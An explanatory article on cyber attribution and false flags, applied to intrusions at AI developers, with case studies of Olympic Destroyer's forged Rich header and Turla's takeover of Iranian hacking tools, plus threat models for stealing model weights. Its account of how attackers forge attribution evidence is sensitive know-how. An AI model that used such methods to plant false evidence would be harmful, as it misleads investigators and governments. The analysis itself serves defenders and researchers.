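# Misattribution and False Flags in Intrusions at AI Developers

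## How investigators decide who broke in, and what AI developers have to protect

In computer security, attribution means judging who carried out an operation against a computer system. The operation may be an intrusion, which is unauthorised access, or a flood of traffic that makes the system unusable without anyone entering it. Companies, police forces and intelligence agencies make these judgements, and governments have based indictments, sanctions and expulsions of diplomats on them. A misattribution is a wrong attribution, whether or not anyone meant to cause it. In a false flag, someone deliberately arranges the evidence so that the blame falls on someone else.

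AI developers, the companies that train or host advanced AI models, now face these problems too. An intruder in a developer's network may be a criminal, an employee, an activist, a foreign state, a state posing as somebody else, or another company's AI agent (a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). These can look much alike early in an investigation. Identifying the intruder matters beyond the company because governments treat advanced AI as a source of national power, and a government that blames a rival for a break-in may draw conclusions about the rival's intentions. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a wrong attribution at an AI developer led one state to act against another, though misattributions, false flags and intrusions at AI developers have each happened separately.

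### From a trace to a sponsor

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, split the investigator's task into levels. The technical level covers how the intruder got in, and the operational level covers what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker ran it. The investigator asks who is responsible and why only at the strategic level. Files and logs can settle much of the technical question but very little of the strategic one, so uncertainty tends to grow as the analysis moves from the first to the second. Even a large amount of technical detail does not remove this uncertainty, because an investigator can know exactly which flaw let the intruder in without knowing who sent him.

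Investigators usually begin with indicators, which are traces that another investigator can check. Some are single items, such as an internet address, a domain name or a scrap of text. Others are calculated, such as a "hash", a short signature computed from a file. The hash stays the same as long as the file does, so a match with the hash of known malware shows that the same program is present. The most informative indicators are combinations of actions, such as emails in a particular style to junior staff, followed by remote connections from their computers to more valuable ones. The means of entry also leaves indicators. When intruders broke into the security firm RSA in 2011, they started with an email entitled "2011 Recruitment Plan". One employee retrieved it from the junk folder and opened it, and the attached spreadsheet gave the intruders their initial access.

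Next, investigators compare the incident with earlier ones and try to group those carried out by the same attacker. They look at infrastructure (the servers, accounts and domains used to run an operation), because attackers reuse it to save money and effort. The significance of that reuse depends on who controls the machine. A server that the attacker owns may point to a place, and a rented one may lead to billing records. A hijacked server leads at first only to another victim. Many hijacked devices under one controller make up a botnet, which the controller may rent out to customers. Investigators also compare tradecraft, an attacker's habitual methods, which change more slowly than addresses and files.

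Code can also link incidents, especially if it is rare and complex. Rid and Buchanan noted that some modules are too common to identify anyone, and that the security firm FireEye had found suppliers, which it called "digital quartermasters", providing the same software to several hacking groups. Working hours can be evidence too. In one American indictment of Chinese officers, prosecutors cited control servers that went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.

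The SolarWinds case is an example of this grouping. In December 2020 FireEye discovered that intruders had hidden malware in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds management program, and had used it to enter US government agencies and large firms. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) lists the evidence that led security firms to attribute the intrusion to APT29, a hacking group that Russia backs. The code resembled the group's earlier malware, and the intruders disguised their control domains with techniques the group had used before. They had also used legitimate credentials to stay inside for months, which fitted the group's record, and the victims were the kind an intelligence service would target. Several kinds of evidence that agree are much stronger than any one of them. But most of this evidence came from comparisons with past campaigns,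 so any mistakes analysts had made about those campaigns could also make this attribution wrong.

A group is still only a label that analysts have given to a pattern, so to get further they try to find the people behind it. Warplanes carry markings, so a government can identify an air force without knowing a single pilot, but Rid and Buchanan observed that in network intrusions the investigator may have to identify a person in order to identify the organisation. Their example is a 2014 report by the security firm CrowdStrike. Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley started with an online handle, "cpyy", that appeared in a series of breaches, and used registration data to trace it to a man called Chen Ping. An online photo album with a folder named "office" showed military hats and a building that Hartley located in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan found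 this convincing, but noted that staff at the security firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

The last step, linking the people to a sponsor, is the hardest. A government may order an operation, pay for it, or leave the hackers alone because their work suits it. A state proxy, a group outside government that acts for a state or with its support, can have its own reasons for a particular operation. The victim's computers seldom hold evidence of sponsorship. The Moonlight Maze investigation examined a long series of break-ins at the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. American officials started with forensic data, then turned to intercepted communications and human sources. They even checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. From this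 evidence they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan describe as reasonable certainty.

Few companies can do this. An AI developer has its own logs, perhaps a security contractor, and whatever an intelligence agency chooses to share. If the agency keeps its evidence secret, outsiders have to take its conclusion on trust.

The steps do not run in a fixed order. An intercepted message may reveal an operation before any technical trace appears, and analysts can find a new file that makes them reconsider a grouping they thought was settled. Rid and Buchanan reject checklists for this reason. They describe attribution as an art as much as a science, and say it depends on experienced people asking good questions and testing rival explanations. Attribution also depends on how much anyone cares about the answer. If an intrusion has done no obvious damage,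 a company may patch the hole and never pay to investigate where the intrusion came from.

Prejudice can distort investigators' judgement. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example based on the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. If Saudi investigators found that a few local Shia activists were behind it, they might be tempted to assume that Iran had given the orders, even if no evidence linked Iran to the attack. The attribution could then be wrong even if every technical finding was right.

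Rani and colleagues hope that machine learning will make attribution faster and less subjective. It may well make attribution faster, but the gain in objectivity is more doubtful, since a program that learns from past attributions will also learn their errors. Governments have become better at attribution since the 1990s. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* describes the process as still tedious, but points out that much of the significant activity has been attributed, contrary to the common belief that the problem is insoluble.

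### What a confidence level claims

Analysts often attach a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, to a judgement. The level describes how well the judgement is supported, based on how good the sources are, how many of them are independent, and how much of the reasoning rests on assumption. US intelligence practice keeps confidence separate from likelihood, so an analyst can think it likely that a state was responsible but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on a single source.

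A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong, as the US agencies warned in their January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment also gave separate confidence levels for separate claims. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign, but the NSA had only moderate confidence that he had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances.

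"High confidence" that one group carried out two intrusions does not mean high confidence that a ministry employed the group, let alone high confidence about the ministry's plans. A headline can easily omit this distinction.

### Who did it, what they wanted, what they will do next

Most public arguments about attribution mix together the questions of who broke in, what they wanted, and what they will do next. Each question requires different evidence, and investigators can get one right while getting another wrong.

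Infrastructure, code, tradecraft and people can all provide evidence of who broke in. The best evidence of what the intruder wanted is usually what they looked for. Rid and Buchanan give some rough rules: stolen card numbers suggest organised crime, product designs suggest economic espionage, and papers on military or political strategy suggest an intelligence agency. Sometimes the malware itself includes the intruder's search terms. Malware from Ouroboros, an operation that came to light in 2014, contained the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

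Investigators can only forecast what intruders will do next, because no log contains the answer. They may correctly identify the state responsible and establish that it copied documents, yet not know whether it will use the same access next year to destroy something. The state's own officials may not have decided. A government that finds a rival in its networks still has to act on some guess about what the rival will do, so even a sound attribution can lead to a bad decision.

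### Honest error and planted evidence

Investigators can blame the wrong party even when nobody is trying to deceive them. They may trace an attack to an address in one country and blame that country, when the machine there is part of a botnet rented by a customer somewhere else. Analysts may mistake two groups for one because both buy their tools from the same supplier. Activity during office hours in Shanghai could also come from Perth, Manila or Taipei, which share its time zone. When a travelling employee logs in at an odd time, a nervous security team may mistake them for a spy.

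In a false flag, someone plants or imitates evidence to implicate a particular culprit, as the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware did in 2018 when they forged signs of North Korean work. Doing this requires some knowledge of what investigators look for, and it can fail, so a false flag does not always lead to misattribution.

Intruders try to hide far more often than they try to frame someone else. Most capable intruders route their traffic through other people's machines to stay hidden, and the country where the last machine is located may mean nothing to them. An investigator may honestly mistake that country for the culprit, or may wrongly conclude that the intruder meant to frame it when the machine was only convenient. The possibility of false flags also gives every guilty party a defence. An accused government can always say that someone framed it, but showing that an indicator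 is easy to forge does not show that anyone forged it.

### Why spying looks like preparation for an attack

Espionage and sabotage begin in the same way. The intruder studies the target from outside (reconnaissance), gets in, and sets up lasting access with stolen passwords or hidden programs that survive a restart and a routine clean-up. The intruder also explores the network to learn which machines matter. A spy then copies data, while a saboteur may wait. Security specialists call it pre-positioning when an intruder gains and keeps access in order to disrupt the system later. Until the disruption comes, the victim sees much the same evidence as in a case of espionage.

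Stuxnet was malware built for sabotage, and it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Duqu, which researchers found in 2011, shared so much unusual code with Stuxnet that they were reasonably certain the same people wrote both. But the security firm Symantec, whose analysis Rid and Buchanan quote, found that Duqu had general remote-access functions in place of Stuxnet's sabotage component. The shared code was therefore strong evidence of who was behind Duqu but poor evidence of what they would do next, because attackers can use remote access either to gather information or to deliver something more harmful.

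Ben Buchanan built a theory of conflict on this overlap in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. International-relations scholars had long described a security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself for protection makes its neighbour less safe. Buchanan argued that intrusions produce a version of it. States that want the option of a cyber attack in a future crisis have to break in early, because the preparation takes a long time. States with purely defensive aims also break into foreign networks, to learn what others are planning against them. A state that discovers an intruder cannot reliably tell whether the intrusion is defensive or preparation for an attack. It therefore has reason to fear the worst and respond, perhaps with intrusions of its own, which the other side will discover and find just as threatening. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict.

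This pressure alone is not enough to predict how any given case will end. Governments find foreign spies in their networks fairly often, and mostly tolerate it or respond in kind. The United States responded to SolarWinds with sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats, even though the intruders could have used their access destructively. It is less clear whether governments would stay as calm about an intrusion at a leading AI developer, because some strategists expect advanced AI to give its owner a decisive advantage. Only that expectation makes preventive sabotage (damage to a rival's AI project before the advantage arrives) thinkable.

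### What an AI developer holds

The assets fall into four main groups, and each attracts more than one kind of intruder.

| Asset | What it is | Who has a reason to go after it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model outside the developer's control. | States, competitors, criminals who hope to sell the copy or demand a ransom, activists who want the model public |
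| Training code | The programs and accumulated know-how for making the next model | Competitors, states with AI projects of their own, employees on their way to another firm |
| Training runs | Long computations, often weeks or months, that turn data into a new model | States that want to measure or delay a rival's progress, opponents of the technology, disgruntled staff |
| Customer data | Conversations, uploaded files, account and payment details | Criminals, and intelligence services with an interest in particular users |

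The rough rules for inferring a culprit from the target work less well at AI developers than at banks. Almost anyone could want a model's weights, so an investigator could infer little about the thief from their theft. A state is the obvious suspect, but investigators would still need evidence that it was responsible. What the intruder might do next is a more pressing question for training runs than for other assets, because an intruder who can read a run's progress may also be able to corrupt its data or stop it. The victim may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to watch or to interfere.

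The developers' own lists are similar. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe its risks to investors when it filed for a stock-market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that hackers could access information about its models, other intellectual property and finances, as well as users' personal data. It named states, state-sponsored actors and its own insiders as possible sources of the threat.

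Advanced models have also become useful hacking tools, which gives attackers another reason to target their developers and makes intrusions harder to attribute. Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects foreign governments and other bad actors to try harder to access its newest models as the models' hacking abilities improve. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that security researchers and others have used its models to find and exploit weaknesses at other companies, including AI developers, sometimes under bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Signs that a particular model was used in an intrusion therefore identify the tool but not the person directing it, who may be a criminal, a spy or a researcher with permission.

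### How exposed developers are now

In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the newspaper described the companies' advanced systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, which could lead to catastrophic misuse. The reviews placed both companies at or just below level three of five under standards written by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

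The scale is almost certainly the one in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines each level by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

- Level one is enough against amateurs.
- Level two is enough against professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with modest resources.
- Level three should hold against crime syndicates and insiders.
- Level four should hold against most standard operations of the leading state hacking agencies.
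- Level five is meant to withstand most of the operations to which the most capable of those agencies give top priority.

A company at level three can therefore expect to stop a well-organised criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. A company just below that level cannot fully count on stopping the gang.

EconoTimes' short account doesn't name the reviewers or the specific weaknesses they found, so the rating deserves some caution. The rating also describes defences and is not evidence that a state has broken in. A successful theft from a company with level-five defences would itself suggest a very capable state, but at level three or below, insiders and criminal groups remain plausible suspects. If the rating is roughly right, neither company could safely argue that only a government could have carried out a theft.

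Anthropic has been fairly open about the weakness. Johnson quotes the company acknowledging that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and may do so again. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk before they sell shares, so a warning in such a filing is weak evidence that the risk has already materialized. Statements about the past deserve more weight, and the filing includes one about recruitment. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it has already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. Anthropic does not say in the quoted passage that any of these applicants were hired.

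An applicant who did succeed would need no stolen password or malware, because the company would have issued him a laptop and an account. Investigators would start with an employee's name from the logs, but the name would be false. He might be a fraudster who wants a salary, someone working for a competitor, or an intelligence officer, and his access records could look the same in each case until he took something.

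In its filing, Anthropic also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The logs would then show the employee's real name but not who was behind the intrusion. Developers have responded with measures closer to counter-intelligence than to network security. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own employees, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented spaces.

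## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: malware built to look North Korean

The Olympic Destroyer malware struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Within days, security firms had found traces in it that suggested it came from North Korea, China or Russia. The Russian security firm Kaspersky then showed that someone had forged the strongest evidence against North Korea, and in October 2020 the United States and Britain blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Anyone with a copy of the malware can check the forgery, but part of the evidence against the GRU is still secret.

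### What the attack hit

Sang-jin Oh, the Games' head of IT, was in the stadium waiting for the opening ceremony to start at eight in the evening when he learned from a flood of texts that something was wiping the domain controllers in the Games' Seoul data centres, one after another. Domain controllers control who can log in to a network, and most of the Games' services depended on them. Andy Greenberg, a journalist whose book *Sandworm* follows the group behind the attack, described that night on the podcast Darknet Diaries in October 2020. The stadium's Wi-Fi went down, television screens around the site stopped working, and some ticket holders could not get in because the official app had failed. Oh's staff, who looked after 10,000 PCs and 300 servers, kept rebuilding machines that the malware then wiped again. Around midnight they took the whole network offline. The Korean security firm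 AhnLab helped them isolate the malware at about five in the morning, and they finished rebuilding just before eight, in time for the day's first events.

The organisers at first acknowledged only technical problems with non-critical systems. On 11 February they confirmed a cyberattack but gave no details, according to Dark Reading's *Cyberattack Aimed to Disrupt Opening of Winter Olympics*.

The malware was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, each copy collected the passwords stored on its computer, added them to those it already carried, and used them to log in to other machines on the network. Another component, the wiper, spent an hour overwriting files in shared folders. It then deleted backups and event logs, disabled Windows services and restarted the computer, which could no longer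 boot. Kaspersky was puzzled that the attackers left the files on each computer's own disk alone, because they had administrator accounts and could easily have done far more damage.

Each copy also carried the names of the computers whose passwords it had collected, so Kaspersky's researchers could compare copies from different networks and work out where the worm had started. They found at least three starting points: the Games' own network, hotels at South Korean ski resorts, and Atos, a French company that provided IT services to the Games. At one resort the attackers released the worm from the server that controlled the ski gates and lifts, and both stopped working. The resort hosted no Olympic events, but many visitors were staying there. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had picked that server to cause as much inconvenience as possible and get into the news.

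The security firm Recorded Future found more versions of the worm that contained passwords for a large IT supplier. According to its report *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), these versions were compiled (turned from source code into a working program) five minutes before the ones aimed at the organisers. The attackers had evidently prepared for both targets together.

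### Clues to three countries

North Korea and Russia were obvious suspects before anyone had examined the malware. North Korea is formally still at war with South Korea and had attacked its networks many times. Russia had a grievance because the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had barred its athletes from competing under the Russian flag after investigators exposed a state-sponsored doping programme. Since both countries had a motive, security firms looked for evidence in the code.

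On 12 February Talos, the threat-research team of the network company Cisco, published a description of the malware and noted that it resembled NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive worms that had appeared in Ukraine the year before. All three cleared logs and deleted backups in much the same way. But Kaspersky found that the code differed, and security blogs had already printed the commands, so anyone could have copied them. News outlets also seized on a report by CrowdStrike, which had observed a password-stealing campaign in the sports world in late 2017 and attributed it to the Russian group Fancy Bear. Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's vice-president for intelligence, said that no evidence connected Fancy Bear to the Olympic attack.

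Also on 12 February, Intezer, an Israeli firm that compares malware code, announced links between Olympic Destroyer and Chinese groups. Talos later reviewed the findings. The malware shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a group called APT3, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Any two programs built on Mimikatz will share code, no matter who wrote them. A function for generating encryption keys was harder to explain, because Intezer said that only APT10, another group that researchers link to China, had ever used it.

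The North Korean clues pointed to Lazarus, a state-backed group, and its offshoot Bluenoroff, which had attacked a bank in Bangladesh in 2016 through the SWIFT payment network. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file named "evtchk.txt", and Bluenoroff had used one named "evtchk.bat". Talos gave more weight to the similarity between Olympic Destroyer's wiper and Bluenoroff's. Both overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of a large file, and Talos knew of no other malware that did so. But the defence company BAE Systems had published descriptions of Bluenoroff's file names and wiper, so an imitator could have copied them.

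At least one reported clue was a mistake. Microsoft announced that the worm used EternalRomance, a leaked American hacking tool, and withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Talos did find that Olympic Destroyer loaded fragments of a published program for a related tool, EternalBlue, into memory but never used them. The malware's author may have included them to mislead analysts, or may have started a feature and abandoned it.

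Recorded Future had also found small overlaps with Lazarus malware, but on 14 February it declined to attribute the attack to anyone. It argued that a program can measure exactly how much code two files share, but a person has to decide how much is significant. If the analyst treats small enough overlaps as significant, the same file can support a coherent case for blaming North Korea, China or Russia. The firm suspected that someone had planted some of the overlaps to confuse researchers. On 26 February Talos also concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that no one could identify the culprit from the malware alone.

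### The forged header

Kaspersky had meanwhile found what looked like much stronger evidence in the malware's Rich header, a small block of data near the start of Windows programs built with Microsoft's tools. A compiler translates each source file into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces together and writes the header. Microsoft has never documented the header, but researchers have worked out its contents, which Kaspersky's *The devil’s in the Rich header* compares to a bill of materials. Each record has two numbers, one identifying a tool and its build version and the other counting the items that tool contributed. If a program has three C++ source files, for example, the record for the C++ compiler will show a count of three. The block opens with the letters "DanS" and closes with "Rich" and a checksum, which the linker uses as the key to scramble the records.

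Programmers don't normally write or look at this block, so investigators can use it as a fingerprint. Two unrelated programs would have the same header only if their makers used the same versions of the same tools and fed the same number of items through each. A match therefore suggests the two files came from the same working environment, and perhaps from the same project.

On 13 February, four days after the attack, Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware. No other file known to the company, clean or malicious, had the same header. Together with the similar wiping code, this looked like proof that Lazarus was responsible.

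Kaspersky gave slightly different accounts of its researchers' first reaction. Its press release, *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), says the evidence led them to a preliminary conclusion that this was another Lazarus operation, while their technical article on the header says it felt like a false flag from the beginning. The company did not accuse Lazarus publicly, and it had reasons for doubt. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 or more characters and kept those passwords out of the files. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and it was written into the worm, so it protected nothing. A North Korean attack would also have been politically odd, since Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony.

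The researchers therefore checked whether the header matched the program it was attached to. The header described a program with three C++ source files, built in Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from 1998, with some slightly newer Windows libraries. This matched the Bluenoroff file exactly. But the Olympic wiper referred to "mscoree.dll", a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A genuine header would have listed the 2010 tools. This one did not, and it listed Visual Studio 6 code that was not in the file. When Kaspersky built an almost identical program in Visual Studio 2010, the linker produced a completely different header. The only reasonable explanation was that someone had copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware.

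Another copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Somebody in France, where Atos has its headquarters, had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack under the name "olymp.exe". Its Rich header appeared genuine. It also lacked the one-hour delay before shutdown, and its internal timestamp dated it to 10:42 GMT, 18 minutes before the ceremony and well after the worm had started spreading at the ski resort. Kaspersky guesses that the attackers wanted faster results, rebuilt the wiper in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. An attacker can also fake a timestamp, so the hurry is only an inference. But the file makes an innocent explanation of the first header even harder to believe, because it shows the attackers' malware with an unaltered header.

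Kaspersky published the hashes of both files, so anyone who could obtain the files could repeat the comparison. Readers who might hesitate to rely on a Russian company in a case where Russia was a suspect therefore hardly need to take its word for this finding.

The finding ruled out the header as evidence against Lazarus but didn't prove that Lazarus was innocent. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had forged its own fingerprint so that researchers would expose the forgery and look elsewhere. It thought this unlikely, because the plan would work only if someone found an obscure trace and then showed it was fake. If the forger was an outsider, the header didn't help identify them, because anyone with a sample of Bluenoroff's malware and some knowledge of the file format could have copied it.

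### How the GRU became the main suspect

Kaspersky tried to trace the attackers' infrastructure. An infected hotel server had connected to a control server in Argentina. A reseller in Bulgaria had sold the control server in October 2017 to a customer who logged in through Norway using NordVPN, a commercial privacy service. A related web domain had contact details in Sweden, and its owner's email address appeared in the records of a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Nobody has shown that any of these five countries was involved in the attack. Kaspersky noted that Sofacy, its name for Fancy Bear, had previously used both NordVPN and the hosting service through which the attackers bought the domain. But both services sell to anyone with bitcoin, and Kaspersky added that someone might be trying to frame Sofacy.

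Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, made more progress by ignoring the worm. According to Greenberg on Darknet Diaries, Matonis started with an infected Word document that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets months before the ceremony. The attackers had disguised its hidden commands with a program called Malicious Macro Generator. He collected other documents made with the same program and narrowed them down to a few that shared further features. Some of these had targeted Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists, targets that neither North Korea nor China had much reason to pursue.

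Matonis then looked up the web domains that the documents contacted, every internet address those domains had used, and other domains connected with those addresses. After a few steps he found "account-loginserve.com", which he recognised from an FBI alert about hackers who had broken into American state election systems in 2016. In July 2018 US prosecutors blamed those intrusions on the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm. If the same hackers had controlled the domain throughout, the unit had also sent the Olympic emails.

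This is good evidence, but it depends on several links, some weaker than others. Hosting companies reassign internet addresses, so two domains that have used the same address may have had different owners. The emails also had to be linked to the worm, because more than one group could have been attacking the Games. Kaspersky's work at the hotel supports that link, because a hidden program on the infected server closely resembled one in the emailed documents. The attackers had disguised both programs with the same tool, and both used the same encryption method and similar web addresses.

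US officials had reached the same conclusion by other means. In late February 2018, just before the Games closed, two of them told the *Washington Post* anonymously that the GRU had hacked the Olympics and had used North Korean internet addresses and other tricks to shift the blame. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) summarised the story on 25 February, 16 days after the attack. The fuller version in South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) cites an intelligence report that the GRU had access to as many as 300 Olympic computers in early February, but adds that security experts could not say whether that access had caused the disruption at the ceremony. Kaspersky dismissed the story as rumour because the officials offered nothing that outsiders could verify. The objection was reasonable, although the officials'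 account agrees with everything the two governments said later.

A grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 on 15 October 2020, and the charges became public four days later. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), accuses two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing components of Olympic Destroyer. It accuses the others of different operations, including several rounds of deceptive emails to people connected with the Games. It also alleges that the group "purposefully attempted to mimic" the malware of other hackers, including Lazarus, as part of a false flag operation.

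According to *Summary*, a digest of the charges (Fry and Rebo, 2020), prosecutors think the hackers entered the network of the IT company that supported the Games and used it to collect passwords for Olympic systems. They then took over an administrator's account and spread the worm from there. The worm damaged thousands of the IT company's computers but only 30 at the organising committee.

One detail of the indictment matches evidence that Kaspersky had published long before. Prosecutors allege that on 28 December 2017 an officer named Anatoliy Kovalev emailed an infected document under the false name of South Korea's National Counterterrorism Center. Kaspersky had described an infected document that somebody in South Korea uploaded on 29 December, inside an email with the same false sender. The two emails are very probably the same one, or at least part of the same batch. This supports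 the prosecutors' account of the campaign, but outsiders can't check how prosecutors connected the email to Kovalev.

In the indictment, prosecutors present the campaign as a response to the IOC's decision of 5 December 2017 to suspend the Russian Olympic Committee. The suspension cannot have prompted the earliest steps, however, because prosecutors also date the first preparations to early November, and Kaspersky's records show that the control server was bought on 10 October. The officers may have expected the ban, since inquiries into Russian doping had been running for years, or they may have begun with ordinary spying and turned to sabotage later. Either would be consistent with GRU responsibility.

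Britain made its accusation on 19 October, the day the charges became public. According to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), its National Cyber Security Centre had high confidence that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. Britain also said that the unit had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The public evidence for the Chinese disguise is thinner, because the use of Mimikatz explains much of the resemblance to APT3 and nobody has shown that the APT10 function was planted deliberately.

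Moscow has repeatedly denied the allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*. An indictment contains only accusations, and a court would have to presume the six officers innocent, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Russia is unlikely to hand them over for trial. The case for GRU responsibility is still strong, because Matonis's analysis and the two governments' findings agree. If Sofacy is the GRU's Unit 26165, as Western governments believe, Kaspersky's tentative suspicion was right about the country and the agency but wrong about the unit.

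Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery on 8 March 2018, 27 days after the attack. The indictment came two years and eight months after the attack. The deception probably doesn't explain the delay, because American officials were already naming the GRU before Kaspersky published anything about the header. They may have needed time to identify individual officers or to build a case without exposing their sources, and governments may also have been reluctant to confront Russia. Greenberg called the long official silence baffling.

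### What the forgers wanted

Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* suggested that such forgeries could be meant either to incriminate an innocent party or to undermine confidence in security researchers. The Rich header fits the first purpose better, because the malware's makers copied one particular group's fingerprint exactly and put it where only a skilled analyst would look. If they had wanted only to create confusion, they could have used any misleading header or filled the file with obvious clues. The North Korean internet addresses that the US officials described also suggest an attempt to incriminate North Korea, which was a believable culprit for an attack on the South.

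The case for the second purpose rests on the number of clues and the conflicts between them. Someone who wants investigators to blame North Korea gains nothing by adding traces of Chinese malware, which is why Recorded Future suspected an attempt to dilute the evidence. Kaspersky went further and suggested that the whole attack might have been an experiment, in which the attackers watched researchers' reactions to learn how to make a better false flag. It pointed out that the wiper never deleted the worm's own files, as if the attackers wanted someone to find them.

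That theory assumes more planning than the evidence can show. Worms often leave copies of themselves behind, and these attackers were sometimes careless. They sent some of their Olympic emails to a timber company in Slovakia and a finance company in Laos, apparently because the companies' addresses ended in the same letters as those of Korean firms. More importantly, the forged header is the only clue that researchers have proved false. Others may have come from borrowed code, an abandoned feature or analysts reading too much into a small resemblance. If so, the security industry caused some of the confusion itself, and that part is not evidence of what the GRU intended.

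On the public evidence, the attackers probably wanted North Korea to be blamed. It is unclear whether they also meant to discredit attribution, but a failed frame-up could still help them. Talos warned that a government accused of an attack could cite researchers' mistaken findings in its defence. Russia was preparing a similar defence before the Games opened. According to Greenberg, its government predicted that people would accuse it of a cyberattack on the Olympics and said there would be no evidence.

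## Turla, 2017 to 2024: Russian spies working through Iranian and Pakistani hackers' systems

Turla is a Russian espionage group that has repeatedly broken into other hackers' systems and worked from there. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes it to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, a separate agency from the GRU. The group mostly spies on foreign ministries, embassies and defence bodies. Security firms' other names for it include Waterbug and Secret Blizzard. According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years.

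Kaspersky could expose the forged Rich header in Olympic Destroyer because the header did not match the rest of the program. Turla's victims had a harder problem because the servers and malware they found really did come from an Iranian or Pakistani group. Testing those traces would not have shown anything wrong with them, so investigators had to discover that someone else was using them too.

### How Turla took over Iranian tools

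In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published warnings about Neuron and Nautilus, two implants (hidden programs that let an intruder control a computer remotely). The NCSC had found them on several victims' machines alongside Turla's own malware, Snake, so they looked like part of Turla's toolkit.

Then more victims came to light, many of them in the Middle East, and some had no trace of Snake. Internet addresses that researchers associated with Iranian hackers had connected to some of the implants. In a few cases an Iranian-linked address had apparently installed the implant, and Turla's servers had connected to it later. The agency published its revised view in October 2019, in an advisory on which the NSA collaborated. According to NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), both tools were very likely Iranian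 in origin, and the people behind them almost certainly did not know that Turla was using them. (APT, short for advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for a capable and usually state-backed group.)

The two earlier warnings were right that Turla used the tools. But for almost two years, a security team that found Neuron and relied on those warnings might have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

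Turla got the tools by placing its own implants on machines an Iranian group used to run its operations. It copied files and the output of a keylogger, a program that records what people type. These gave Turla lists of the group's active victims, passwords for the group's servers, and the code to build its own copies of Neuron.

Turla first tried the Iranian implants on networks where it already had Snake, and then installed them on new victims. It also searched for web shells, small programs that the Iranians had hidden on victims' web servers to receive commands. The shells accepted only commands encrypted with the right key, which Turla now had. Investigators recovered a log of this search, covering more than 3,500 addresses, from one Snake victim. Turla also logged in to control panels called Poison Frog and used them to order the Iranians' victims' computers to download Turla's tools.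 Researchers attribute Poison Frog to OilRig, an Iranian group also known as APT34 and Crambus.

Turla scanned for web shells in at least 35 countries, according to the advisory. NCSC's press release referred to attacks on dozens of countries, but a scan alone does not show that Turla broke into a system. Most of the victims were in the Middle East.

These victims would have had little reason to suspect Russia. If Turla came in through a web shell, the shell dated from the Iranian intrusion. If it used Poison Frog, the command to download a file came from the same Iranian server that had sent the earlier commands. A security team that recognised the malware and blamed Iran would have been right about who broke in first but would have missed the second intruder. Where Turla itself had installed Neuron on a new victim, blaming Iran would have been wrong.

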